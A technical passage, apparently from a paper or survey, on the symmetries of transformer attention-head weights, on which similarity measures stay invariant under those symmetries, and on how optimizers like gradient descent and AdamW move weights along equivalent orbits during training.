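where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Keys get the same treatment with their own gains, γ_k, and all the heads in a layer commonly share the gains. According to *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), this step comes after W_Q and W_K but before RoPE.

Normalization adds one freedom, because W_Q and W_K can be rescaled by positive factors that no longer have to cancel. Multiplying W_Q by such a factor changes the length of every query, but the division removes that change, and the same holds for W_K and the keys. Code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance is only approximate. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that the remaining sensitivity falls with the cube of the input's length once the query is long enough for the constant to matter little.

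Normalization also rules out some changes of basis, because a change must now scale the lengths of all queries by the same factor, and likewise for keys. Scaling some coordinates more than others violates this. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 1), so their dot product is 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. Doubling the key's first coordinate and halving the query's gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The dot product is still 2, but the cosine falls to 0.8. With equal gains, a normalized score depends only on the cosine, so the score changes.

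Only rotations within the RoPE pairs can still work, and the gains may rule those out too. If a pair's two coordinates have equal query gains and equal key gains, the pair can turn by any angle. If either the query gains or the key gains differ within the pair, it can turn only by 180 degrees, which flips both signs, because other angles would mix coordinates with different gains. For d_h = 128, a head therefore keeps between 2 and 66 free dimensions in W_Q and W_K, compared with 128 under RoPE alone. The scalings of individual pairs now act on the gains. Multiplying a pair's query gains by some factor and dividing its key gains by the same factor leaves the attention scores unchanged. When all heads share the gains, this rescaling applies to the whole layer rather than to individual heads.

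These counts come from checking which changes of basis still cancel. The uniqueness theorems assume unnormalized scores, so they do not rule out further symmetries when scores are normalized.

With normalization, a complete description of a head needs W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K as well as the whole family of QK products, with the gains included in the products. The products are not enough because the squared length of a key, x^T W_K^T W_K x, depends only on W_K among the weights, and the length of a query depends only on W_Q.

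Some models normalize the queries of all the heads in a layer by a single root mean square, and all the keys by another. *SwiftQK* (2026) reports this layerwise normalization in several recent open model series. Rescaling one head's W_Q changes the shared denominator and therefore every other head's scores, so rescaling the query matrices preserves the scores only if they are all rescaled by the same factor. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) shows that a head with relatively short queries stays weak relative to its neighbours, whereas normalizing each head separately would remove the difference. Calculating one head's attention in such a layer also requires the other heads' query and key matrices.

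### Rotating the residual stream

None of the changes so far affect the residual stream. But its d coordinates are also partly arbitrary, and a *residual-stream change of basis* rotates them throughout the model.

The simplest case is a model with RMSNorm. If g is the vector of learned gains and x̂ the residual vector after division by its root mean square, a matrix W that reads the result computes

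W(g ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(g)) x̂

where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. We can therefore replace W by W diag(g) and set all the gains to 1, which is what folding the gains means. Every matrix that reads from a normalization layer has to absorb that layer's gains, including the one that produces the final predictions.

Let R be any d × d rotation or reflection. We multiply the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream, such as W_O, by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from the stream, such as W_Q, W_K and W_V, by R^T on the right. Every residual vector x becomes Rx, which has the same length, so the division has the same effect as before. When a matrix reads the vector, R^T cancels R, so every query, key and value stays the same.

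The head's products do change. If P is the QK product, the new one is

(W_Q R^T)^T (W_K R^T) = R W_Q^T W_K R^T = R P R^T

The OV product and each member of the RoPE family change in the same way. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, add that the whole stream can also be rescaled. Multiplying everything written to the stream by a factor c multiplies every OV product by c and leaves the QK products unchanged, and normalization removes the factor before anything reads the stream.

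The rotation R must be the same in every layer, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. In a model with d = 768, this shared rotation still has 294,528 degrees of freedom.

Without folding, far fewer changes are possible, because a rotation that mixes two coordinates with different gains cannot be moved past the multiplication by g. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalization layer, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the model's function are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The condition held in all five released models whose stored gains Sweeney checked. The restriction applies only while the gains are stored separately, and folding them gives an equivalent model that can be rotated freely.

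### The stricter case of LayerNorm

The layer normalization in GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, which removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation of the stream must not mix this direction with the others. With the gains folded and d = 768, this constraint only reduces the dimension of the set of allowed rotations from 294,528 to 293,761.

Theus and colleagues rewrite the model so that the neighbouring weights absorb layer normalization's mean subtraction. The normalization that remains is equivalent to RMSNorm, so any rotation of the residual stream is a symmetry. The rewritten model computes the same function, but its weights do not fit the original architecture, which uses LayerNorm.

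With separate gains, LayerNorm allows fewer symmetries than RMSNorm. Sweeney shows that the residual stream's coordinates can be reordered, but their signs can only be flipped all at once. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed the model's outputs by as much as 105.8, while permitted changes in seven other models changed their outputs by about 0.0001 at most.

### Comparisons within one model and between models

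Every head in a model has the same R, whatever its layer. Rotating two matrices in the same way does not change the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the cosine similarity between two heads' QK products, or between their OV products, is the same in every rotated version of the model. The products can therefore be compared directly, within or across layers, provided that the gains are folded and that RoPE and query-key normalization are taken into account.

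Separately trained models have no such common basis, because they start from different random weights and nothing makes them use the same coordinates for the same information. Suppose P has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the head's scores depend only on the first coordinate of the stream. After a rotation by 90 degrees, R P R^T has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two products is 0, yet the original and rotated models compute the same function. A low similarity between the QK or OV products of separately trained models is therefore no evidence that their heads differ.

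Theus and colleagues, like Li and Shen, deal with this by estimating a single R from the weights along the residual stream before comparing the heads' products. The models they align do not compute exactly the same function, so no R fits perfectly, and a low similarity after alignment can mean either that the heads differ or that the estimate of R is poor. There is also no complete list of symmetries to correct for. Tran and colleagues write that they know of none that covers all the layers of a deep model together.

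## Analysis: what each similarity measure keeps and what it ignores

A measure of similarity should not depend on how the two heads happen to be stored. The symmetries suggest three tests:

- Rotate the coordinates inside one of the heads, turning its W_Q and W_K together.
- Apply a general invertible change of basis inside one of the heads, such as a shear.
- Rotate the residual stream. Two heads in one model rotate together, while separately trained models can each have their own rotation.

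None of these changes affects what a model with plain attention and folded gains computes, so if one of them changes a similarity score, that score partly depends on how the weights are stored. Passing the tests is not enough, because a measure that gave every pair of heads a score of 1 would pass them all. Each measure can also give a high score to heads that do different things.

One small example will serve for most of the measures. Let d = d_h = 2, let W_Q and W_K both be I, and let M be the shear with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). The rewritten head has

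W_K' = M, with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1)

W_Q' = M^{-T}, with rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1)

Its QK product is M^{-1}M = I, as before, so the head attends exactly as it did.

### Raw cosine and the best rotation

Write ⟨W, W'⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, also called the inner product of two matrices. Raw cosine similarity is

cos(W, W') = ⟨W, W'⟩ / (‖W‖_F ‖W'‖_F)

The raw cosine between the old and new key matrices is 2 / (√2 · √11) = 0.43, and the query matrices give the same value. Raw cosine passes only the test in which both heads rotate with the residual stream.

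Orthogonal Procrustes similarity tries to correct for the head's coordinates. It looks for the rotation or reflection S of those coordinates that brings one matrix closest to the other:

max over S of ⟨SW, W'⟩ / (‖W‖_F ‖W'‖_F) = ‖W' W^T‖_* / (‖W‖_F ‖W'‖_F)

Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The shear M has singular values of about 3.30 and 0.30, so the best rotation raises the similarity from 0.43 to 3.61 / 4.69 = 0.77. No rotation can raise it further, because a shear stretches some directions and squeezes others, and a rotation does neither. The same rotation is also best for the query matrices, where it again gives 0.77.

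*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) treats rotations as the only freedom in W_Q and W_K, on the grounds that a general change of basis would not preserve the dot product of query and key. That is true if the same matrix multiplies both, but the dot product is preserved if the queries are multiplied by the inverse transpose of the matrix that multiplies the keys. The QK product, which the paper recommends as an invariant, is also unchanged in this general case. The mistake would matter to someone who relied on Procrustes similarity and took a score of 0.77 as evidence that the head had changed.

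Fitting a rotation also raises the score of unrelated heads. Two random matrices the size of a GPT-2 small query matrix have a raw cosine near 0 but a Procrustes similarity of about 0.25, because S is fitted to maximize any chance agreement between them.

Procrustes similarity can also overstate how similar two heads are. If W_K changes from I to −I while W_Q stays the same, every attention score changes sign, yet fitting a separate rotation to each matrix gives a perfect similarity for both. The symmetry requires fitting one S to both matrices together, which gives a similarity of 0.

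### Measures that rotate the wrong side

Yamagiwa and colleagues include a Procrustes similarity among the baselines in their comparison of measures, but theirs rotates the d coordinates of the residual stream instead of the d_h coordinates of the head. The formula looks much the same, and the invariances are nearly reversed. Their other baseline, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), has the same property. Researchers usually apply CKA to a network's activations. Applied to weights in this way, it subtracts the mean row from each matrix to get W_c and W'_c, and then compares tables of dot products between rows:

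CKA(W, W') = ⟨W_c W_c^T, W'_c W'_c^T⟩ / (‖W_c W_c^T‖_F ‖W'_c W'_c^T‖_F)

Rotating the residual stream leaves every dot product between rows unchanged, even if the rotation applies to only one of the two heads, but rotating a head's internal coordinates mixes the rows and changes their dot products. Suppose W_K has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and we rotate the head's coordinates by 90 degrees. The head still computes the same function, but the residual-side Procrustes similarity between the old and new key matrices is 0.8, and CKA without mean subtraction is 0.47.

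Both measures can also fail in the opposite and worse way, by giving a high score to heads that read different directions. If two heads' key matrices each have perpendicular rows of length 1, both measures give a score of exactly 1, even if one head reads the first 64 coordinates of the residual stream and the other reads the last 64. Real heads come close enough to this case for it to matter. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, query with query, key with key and so on, and found a mean of 0.88 for this Procrustes similarity and 0.81 for CKA, even though the pairs shared on average only about 12% of the directions they read or wrote.

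Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Properties of Monolingual BERTs with Typological Classification among Languages*, argue that ordinary CKA is unsuitable for weights because both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix matter. Their alternative, biCKA, applies CKA to a larger matrix with W in one block and W^T in the other. The score then combines two overlaps:

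⟨W W^T, W' W'^T⟩ + ⟨W^T W, W'^T W'⟩

Rotating coordinates inside one model's heads changes the first overlap, and rotating that model's residual stream changes the second. The combined score therefore fails both tests, while each overlap alone would fail only one.

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared BERT models trained on different languages and found that the similarity of middle-layer weights tracked the syntactic similarity of the languages. This is weak evidence that the middle layers compute similar things, because weight similarity can vary even between models with unrelated bases. For such models, the expected overlap of two n × n tables G and G' is tr(G)tr(G')/n, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. After normalization, this expected overlap depends only on how close to equal the singular values of each matrix are.

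### Cosine similarity of products

Both kinds of head-internal change cancel in the QK product P = W_Q^T W_K, so the cosine similarity of two QK products passes those tests and is 1 for the sheared head. The same is true of the OV product.

We can calculate the cosine without forming the d × d products. Reordering the factors inside the trace gives

⟨W_Q^T W_K, W_Q'^T W_K'⟩ = ⟨W_Q W_Q'^T, W_K W_K'^T⟩

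Both matrices on the right are d_h × d_h, so each has 4,096 entries in GPT-2 small. For OV products, the corresponding matrices are W_O^T W_O' and W_V W_V'^T. The norms come from applying the same formula to a head and itself.

For the sheared head, W_Q W_Q'^T has rows (1, −3) and (0, 1), and W_K W_K'^T has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying their matching entries gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the inner product is 2. Each head's query-key product has a squared norm of 2, so the cosine is 2/2 = 1. With RoPE, replacing W_K by Θ_n W_K in both heads gives the comparison at relative distance n.

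*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) uses this inner product to measure how diverse a model's heads are. It collects the inner products of all pairs of heads in a table G and replaces G with HGH, where H = I − (1/n)·11^T and n is the number of heads. This has the same effect as subtracting the average QK product from every head, but doesn't require computing the average. Without the subtraction, a component common to all heads would make every pair look similar. A principal component analysis of HGH then estimates how many independent patterns the heads contain.

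Two heads can have a product cosine of 1 and still attend differently. If one QK product is ten times the other, the cosine is 1, but the head with the larger product attends much more selectively. The ratio of the norms is therefore worth reporting next to the cosine.

The directions that the matrices scale most also dominate the score. If two OV products are diagonal, with entries (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, although the heads write opposite things in response to the second coordinate. Whether that matters depends on the inputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix A is the average squared length of Ax over inputs x that vary equally in all directions. ⟨A, B⟩ is the average dot product of Ax and Bx over the same inputs. Real residual vectors are concentrated in some directions, so the cosine counts directions that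 those vectors rarely occupy.

Weighting by the actual inputs would correct this. If C is the average of xx^T over real residual vectors, the average dot product of the two outputs is tr(A C B^T). In the example, if the first coordinate is typically a tenth as large as the second and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity falls from 0.98 to 0. But estimating C requires running texts through the model, and the main advantage of comparing weights is that it avoids this.

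The QK product also contains components that softmax cancels. Bento acknowledges this problem for ρ, the measure of positional capacity, but argues that weight decay reduces it by slightly shrinking all weights during training, so that components that do nothing useful should fade. The errors should therefore be small in models trained with weight decay, but this argument does not bound them. Centring the weights removes the component that has no effect because of LayerNorm.

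### Singular values and eigenvalues

Product cosines fail between separately trained models because each model has its own residual basis. Singular values avoid this problem because rotating the residual stream by R turns P into RPR^T, which stretches space by the same factors as P, but along rotated directions. A head's list of singular values therefore passes all the tests, and heads can be compared without estimating R.

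Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use these values to trace where a model came from, together with the eigenvalues of the small matrix W_Q W_K^T. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses (some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which describe rotation as well). A head-internal change of basis turns the small matrix into

M^{-T} (W_Q W_K^T) M^T

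which has the same eigenvalues. A residual rotation cancels inside it. These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the full QK product, so a 64 × 64 calculation is enough to find them.

Singular values and eigenvalues respond differently to small changes in the weights. By Weyl's inequality, which Zhang and colleagues cite, a change to a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the change. Eigenvalues can move much further. The matrix with rows (1, 1000) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, and changing its 0 to 0.001 moves them to 0 and 2. Different eigenvalues therefore don't necessarily mean a large change in the weights.

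Neither the singular values nor the eigenvalues determine the head. The QK products I and −I have the same singular values but opposite effects on attention. Their eigenvalues differ, but the diagonal products with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same singular values and the same eigenvalues, even though one head reads only the first coordinate and the other reads only the second. A rotation could make these two heads equivalent if they are in separate models, but within the same model they do different things. In GPT-2 small, specifying a QK product of rank 64 takes 94,208 numbers, and the singular values are 64 of them.

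Bento proposes a fuller signature for each head: the eigenvalues of the QK product, the singular values of the OV product, and the norm of the difference between the results of multiplying the two products in each order. This signature also passes all the tests but is still incomplete. For example, two heads with QK product I and diagonal OV products with entries (1, 2) and (1, −2) have identical signatures, but no rotation of the residual stream turns one head into the other. Comparing signatures can therefore rule out that two heads are equivalent but can't establish it.

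### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Another approach compares only the subspaces a head reads from or writes to. The rows of W_K span a d_h-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and the head's keys depend only on the part of each residual vector inside that subspace. The columns of W_O span the subspace the head writes to. An invertible change of basis inside the head changes these rows and columns but not the subspaces they span.

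Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The smallest possible angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other is θ_1. The next, θ_2, is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to d_h. To calculate them, let the columns of U and U' be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The singular values of U^T U' are the cosines of the principal angles. The *projection kernel* that Yamagiwa and colleagues use adds up their squares:

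PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i = ‖U^T U'‖_F²

PK runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to d_h, when they coincide. If each subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, PK is the number of axes they share.

The unit vectors are essential. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for reading principal angles from the product of two heads' key matrices without first replacing their rows by perpendicular unit vectors. In the shear example, both angles are zero, but the singular values of W_K W_K'^T are 3.30 and 0.30. The first can't be a cosine because it exceeds 1, and the second would give an angle of 72 degrees. The same paper objects to comparing vectors in two heads' internal coordinates against a baseline of uniformly random directions. A change of basis alters both the vectors' cosine similarity and the uniform distribution, so the test's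 result depends on the choice of basis.

For subspaces of the residual stream, a random baseline does make sense. When the two subspaces are random, U^T U' has d_h² entries, and each has an average square of 1/d, because a random unit vector spreads its length evenly over d coordinates. The average PK is therefore d_h²/d. For GPT-2 small this is 64²/768, or 5.33 out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derived the variance:

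2 d_h² (d − d_h)² / (d² (d − 1)(d + 2))

This gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a PK of 6 would be six standard deviations above chance. But we learn little about a particular pair from a score above chance, because the average PK over all pairs of heads, comparing matrices of the same type, was 7.65, about 21 standard deviations above the random level. One likely reason is that many heads use the same heavily occupied part of the stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues also warn against treating the formula as a significance test, because even the matrix types whose scores came closest to it had a visibly different spread. It is better to compare a pair's score with those of other pairs of heads in the same model.

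The baseline also depends on the model's dimensions. It is 4 for BLOOM-560M and about 4.6 for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two other models in the study, although both have 64-dimensional heads like GPT-2. The same PK therefore indicates slightly more overlap beyond chance in BLOOM than in GPT-2.

Two heads can have the same subspaces and use them differently. We can write any QK product as U_Q C U_K^T, where C is a d_h × d_h matrix that determines which query directions respond to which key directions. The projection kernel depends on U_Q and U_K but not on C, so heads with QK products I and −I get the maximum score for both queries and keys. The kernel also weights every direction equally, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one. Product cosine has the opposite problem, because a head's strongest directions can dominate the score. A high score on both measures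 is therefore more convincing evidence that two heads are similar than a high score on only one.

### The composition score

The measures so far ask whether two heads are alike. Elhage and colleagues designed the *composition score* for a different question, namely how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. If A is the earlier head's OV product and P' is the later head's QK product, the score for the later head's keys is

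CS = ‖P' A‖_F / (‖P'‖_F ‖A‖_F)

The score uses P'^T in place of P' for queries, and the later head's OV product for values. It lies between 0 and 1. For unrelated directions it is about 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the amount expected for random matrices.

A high score does not mean that the heads do the same job. It also does not show what the later head does with what it reads, because reversing the sign of that head's product leaves the score unchanged.

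Because the score uses complete products, neither kind of head-internal change affects it. A rotation of the whole residual stream doesn't either. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise a separate objection, which is easy to mistake for a failure of this invariance. For any invertible d × d matrix B,

P' A = (P' B)(B^{-1} A)

but the norms of P'B and B^{-1}A generally differ from those of P' and A, so the score depends on where we divide the product. B acts on the residual stream between the heads, not on the coordinates inside either one. In a model with normalization and folded gains, the known changes of basis for the stream are rotations and an overall rescaling, and both leave the score the same. The objection would matter more in a model without normalization, where a general B could be a symmetry. Product cosines would then fail as well.

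A simplified version of the score uses W_Q' and W_O in place of the full products. It does not change under rotations inside the heads, but it does change under shears, so its values depend partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights each head stores.

The full score favors large directions, as product cosine does. In GPT-2 small, its square is a sum of 4,096 terms, one for each pairing of a direction the earlier head writes with a direction the later head reads. Each term is weighted by the squares of the two directions' singular values. For most of the highest-scoring head pairs that Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, the largest 10 to 100 terms made up most of the total. The projection kernel is the same sum with every singular value set to 1 and without the normalization.

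This difference matters most among the highest scores. Across all pairs of an earlier and a later head, the two measures ranked pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is a selection effect, since keeping only pairs that score high on at least one measure weakens any correlation. Still, the top-ranked pairs differ largely between the two measures.

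Yamagiwa and colleagues also report that the score for values tends to fall as the norms in its denominator rise, with a rank correlation of −0.39. They take this as a sign that the score is sensitive to the size of the weights. But multiplying a whole product by 10 doesn't change the score, so the correlation must come from some other difference between heads with large and small norms.

### Products in token space

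The last approach replaces the coordinates of the residual stream with something every model using the same tokenizer has in common, the tokens themselves. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and let U_out be the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, which converts the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token. Two matrices then describe a head:

E^T (W_Q^T W_K) E and U_out (W_O W_V) E

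An entry of the token-level QK matrix measures how strongly one token attends to another, and an entry of the token-level OV matrix measures how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Elhage and colleagues read entries this way in their example of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

Rotating the residual stream rotates the embeddings too, so R cancels in both matrices. Token-space comparisons therefore pass all the tests, even between models with different values of d. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which would mean about 2.5 billion entries per matrix, but the calculation can again stay small. For two models with embeddings E_1 and E_2, let X = E_1 E_2^T. The inner product of their QK matrices in token space is

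⟨W_Q X W_Q'^T, W_K X W_K'^T⟩

This is the earlier formula with X inserted to translate between the two models' coordinates.

The translation covers only what the embeddings contain, which is most of what a head receives in the first layer. In later layers, the residual stream also contains information that earlier layers added, such as information about the preceding token. Two heads can respond identically to every embedding and still process this added information differently.

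Rare tokens can also distort the comparison. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, tokens the model rarely predicts tend to have longer unembedding vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vectors as embeddings, so an unweighted sum over the vocabulary gives these tokens extra influence. Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the mean vector from each token's vector, scale the result to length 1, and project it onto a head's subspace. They then list the tokens with the longest projections.

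Some of the lists have a clear theme. One head in a late layer had many words about politics, another had personal pronouns, and a third had punctuation such as "?" and "!". Lists from early layers were harder to interpret. A list shows what the subspace contains but not how the head uses it. The team used a large collection of web text to test whether heads raised the probability of their listed tokens, but the results had no clear interpretation.

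The method is also slightly sensitive to how a head's weights are stored. It passes each column of the head's matrix through the model's final layer normalization, which adds the same learned offset to every column. Because of this offset, flipping a column's sign inside the head changes the subspace. The effect is small because the old and new subspaces share at least 63 of their 64 dimensions.

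### The measures compared

In the table, "same" means the score does not change. The first two tests change the basis inside only one head. The CKA rows use the residual-side overlap without subtracting means.

| Measure | Rotation inside a head | Any invertible change inside a head | Residual rotation, both heads | Residual rotation, one model only | What can still differ at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
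| Raw cosine | changes | changes | same | changes | The other matrix of the pair |
| Procrustes, rotating head coordinates | same | changes | same | changes | The other matrix, if fitted separately |
| Procrustes, rotating the residual stream | changes | changes | same | same | Where the head reads or writes |
| Linear CKA on rows | changes | changes | same | same | Where the head reads or writes |
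| biCKA | changes | changes | same | changes | The matrix's sign, and the other matrix |
| Cosine of QK or OV products | same | same | same | changes | Strength, and the other product |
| Singular values of products | same | same | same | same | Directions and signs |
| Projection kernel | same | same | same | changes | How the head uses the subspace |
| Composition score on products | same | same | same | changes | Whether the later head reinforces or cancels |
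| Cosine in token space | same | same | same | same | Response to anything but bare embeddings |

For heads in one model, the cosine of products and the projection kernel pass every test that applies. For heads in separately trained models, only singular values and token-space comparisons are invariant to all the symmetries without alignment. Singular values discard the directions, and token-space comparisons are least informative in deep layers.

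### Canonical forms

We can convert every head to an agreed basis and then compare the stored matrices, instead of choosing a measure that ignores the basis. The converted version of a head is its *canonical form*. It must be the same for every point on an orbit, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

Making the norms of W_Q and W_K equal fixes only one number. A stronger condition is

W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T

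Every full-rank head has such a balanced version, which also has the smallest sum of squared weights of any version. In the shear example, the sum is 22 for the rewritten matrices and 4 for the balanced ones. Weight decay favours small sums, and *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) notes that it biases training towards a particular version of each head. But rotating a balanced version gives another balanced version, so the raw cosine of two balanced heads can be close to 0 even when they compute the same function.

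The singular value decomposition removes the rotations too. It writes the QK product as P = UΣV^T, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is diagonal, with the singular values in decreasing order. We then set

W_Q = Σ^{1/2} U^T and W_K = Σ^{1/2} V^T

If the singular values are all different and none is zero, this form is unique except for signs. Flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves P the same, so a 64-dimensional head has 2^64 equivalent versions. We can fix the signs by convention, for example by making the entry with the largest absolute value in each column of U positive.

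If two singular values are equal, no such convention is enough, because their singular vectors can be rotated into each other. In the shear example, which is the extreme case, the QK product is I, so all the singular values are 1 and any rotation gives an equally valid form.

Nearly equal singular values cause a different problem. Two heads with diagonal QK products whose entries are (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) behave almost identically, and the cosine similarity of their products is above 0.9999. But sorting the singular values by size puts the first coordinate first in one head and second in the other, so the cosine similarity of their canonical key matrices is 0. A canonical form can therefore confirm that two sets of weights compute exactly the same thing, but it is a poor basis for judging how similar two different heads are. The cosine similarity of the products avoids this problem because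 it changes smoothly with the weights.

We can't use this decomposition to rewrite a head with RoPE, because the decomposition mixes coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates at different speeds. We can still put each pair into a standard form separately. We scale the pair until its two rows have the same combined norm in W_Q and in W_K, then rotate it until its entries in a pre-chosen column of W_K are a positive number and zero. Doing this for every pair removes all 128 degrees of freedom in how a 128-dimensional head can be rewritten. The rotation angle is undetermined if both entries in the chosen column are zero, and if they are small, a slight change in the weights can change the angle a lot.

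## Controlled experiments: what training does with the freedom, and how to read weight changes after fine-tuning

Separately trained models have no common basis, but a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, with the same head order and the same coordinates for the residual stream and inside every head. This is the best case for comparing raw weights. If training never moved weights along an orbit, every difference between the stored matrices would reflect a change in what the head computes. *DeformAr*, which compares flattened query, key and value matrices before and after fine-tuning, would then need no correction. Whether training moves weights along an orbit depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

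### Gradient descent and the conserved quantity

The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. In plain attention, the loss L depends on W_Q and W_K only through the QK product P. If G is the d × d matrix of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of P, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_Q = W_K G^T

∂L/∂W_K = W_Q G

Now take a very small change of basis, M = I + εS, where S is any d_h × d_h matrix. It moves W_Q in the direction −S^T W_Q and W_K in the direction S W_K. The inner product of the gradient with this movement is

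−tr(G W_K^T S^T W_Q) + tr(G^T W_Q^T S W_K) = 0

The terms cancel because transposing a product, or moving its last factor to the front, doesn't change its trace. A gradient step is therefore perpendicular to the orbit. This also follows without the algebra, because the loss is constant along the orbit and so has no slope in that direction. Sidharth SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, derives an equivalent identity between the two gradients, which held to about 14 decimal places in numerical checks.

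Morrow derives a further consequence for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow,

d/dt (W_Q W_Q^T) = −(W_K G^T W_Q^T + W_Q G W_K^T)

and W_K W_K^T changes at exactly the same rate. The difference between them,

C = W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

therefore stays constant throughout training. The same calculation for the other pair shows that W_V W_V^T − W_O^T W_O stays constant too.

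In a one-dimensional head, this determines the weights almost completely. If W_Q = 1 and W_K = 6, then C = 1 − 36 = −35. If gradient flow then raises the product W_Q W_K from 6 to 12, W_Q must end at about 1.93 and W_K at about 6.22, the only positive numbers with that product and that C.

In larger heads, C leaves more of the head's position on the orbit undetermined. C is symmetric, so for d_h = 64 it contains 2,080 independent numbers, while the orbit has 4,096 dimensions. If C is zero, it stays zero when the queries and keys rotate together. The conservation law therefore does not prevent many steps from adding up to a rotation, even though each step is perpendicular to the orbit. With RoPE, even less stays constant. For each coordinate pair, training conserves only the difference between the squared norms of its rows in W_Q and in W_K.

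### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Practical training departs from gradient flow in several ways. Each step has a finite size η and changes C by η² times the difference between g_Q g_Q^T and g_K g_K^T, where g_Q and g_K are the two gradients. Momentum replaces the current gradient with an average of recent ones. Each older gradient was perpendicular to the orbit at the weights where it was computed, but it may not be perpendicular at the current weights.

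Adam, the basis of the optimizer most often used for language models, uses momentum and also divides each entry of the update by the recent typical size of that entry's gradient. In the one-dimensional head with weights 1 and 6, the gradient is proportional to (6, 1), which is perpendicular to the orbit's direction, (−1, 6). Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1), and about a third of its squared length lies along the orbit.

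Weight decay multiplies both matrices by the same number, slightly below 1, at every step. This shrinks C but leaves the ratio of the two norms unchanged. If gradient descent then restores the size of the product, C stays at its reduced value and the norms become more equal. Together, weight decay and gradient descent therefore push a head towards a balanced version, although neither does so alone.

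Morrow tested these predictions by training nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of GPT, for 5,000 steps to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. One run used gradient descent on small batches, a second added slight weight decay, a third used AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and a fourth used AdamW with the query and key matrices rebalanced every 200 steps. For each update, Morrow calculated the share of its squared length that lay along the orbit.

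This share was smallest under gradient descent, larger with weight decay and largest under AdamW, where it reached about 1/(2H) in some heads, or 8% for a layer with six heads. An update in a random direction would have the same share on average, because the orbit accounts for 1/(2H) of the dimensions of W_Q and W_K. So although Morrow describes the AdamW updates as effectively covering the directions that have no effect, AdamW seems only to lack gradient descent's bias away from the orbit.

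As the theory predicts, the norm of the conserved quantity C stayed constant under gradient descent, fell slowly with weight decay and changed substantially under AdamW. AdamW made the query matrix larger than the key matrix in some heads and smaller in others, with the largest differences in the first layer. In further runs with gradient descent, smaller learning rates produced less drift, as expected if the finite step size causes the drift.

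Rebalancing had no visible effect on the loss. Morrow's figures show one representative run per setting, each starting from random weights. They establish that AdamW moves weights along the orbit, but not how far it moves them during a short fine-tuning run.

### Equivalent models that train differently

Position on the orbit affects how a model learns, though not what it computes. If we multiply W_Q by c and divide W_K by c, the gradient of W_Q becomes c times smaller, but W_Q needs updates c times larger for the model to stay equivalent to the original.

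Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proved that no standard optimizer makes this adjustment when both models use the same learning rate. The theorem covers methods that update each matrix using only that matrix's own past and present gradients. Gradient descent makes the update c times smaller instead of larger. Adam leaves it roughly the same size, as does Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients. A method that used information from both matrices of a pair could make the adjustment.

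In one of Kim's examples, a single training step makes two equivalent models differ. One model has two weights of 1, the other has weights of 10 and 0.1, and both compute the product of their weights, which is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step subtracts 0.01 from every weight, which changes the products to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 and 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.899.

Under gradient descent, rotating a head's W_Q and W_K together rotates their gradients in the same way, so rotated copies of the head stay equivalent throughout training. They generally do not stay equivalent under Adam, because Adam rescales each gradient entry separately and a rotation mixes the entries.

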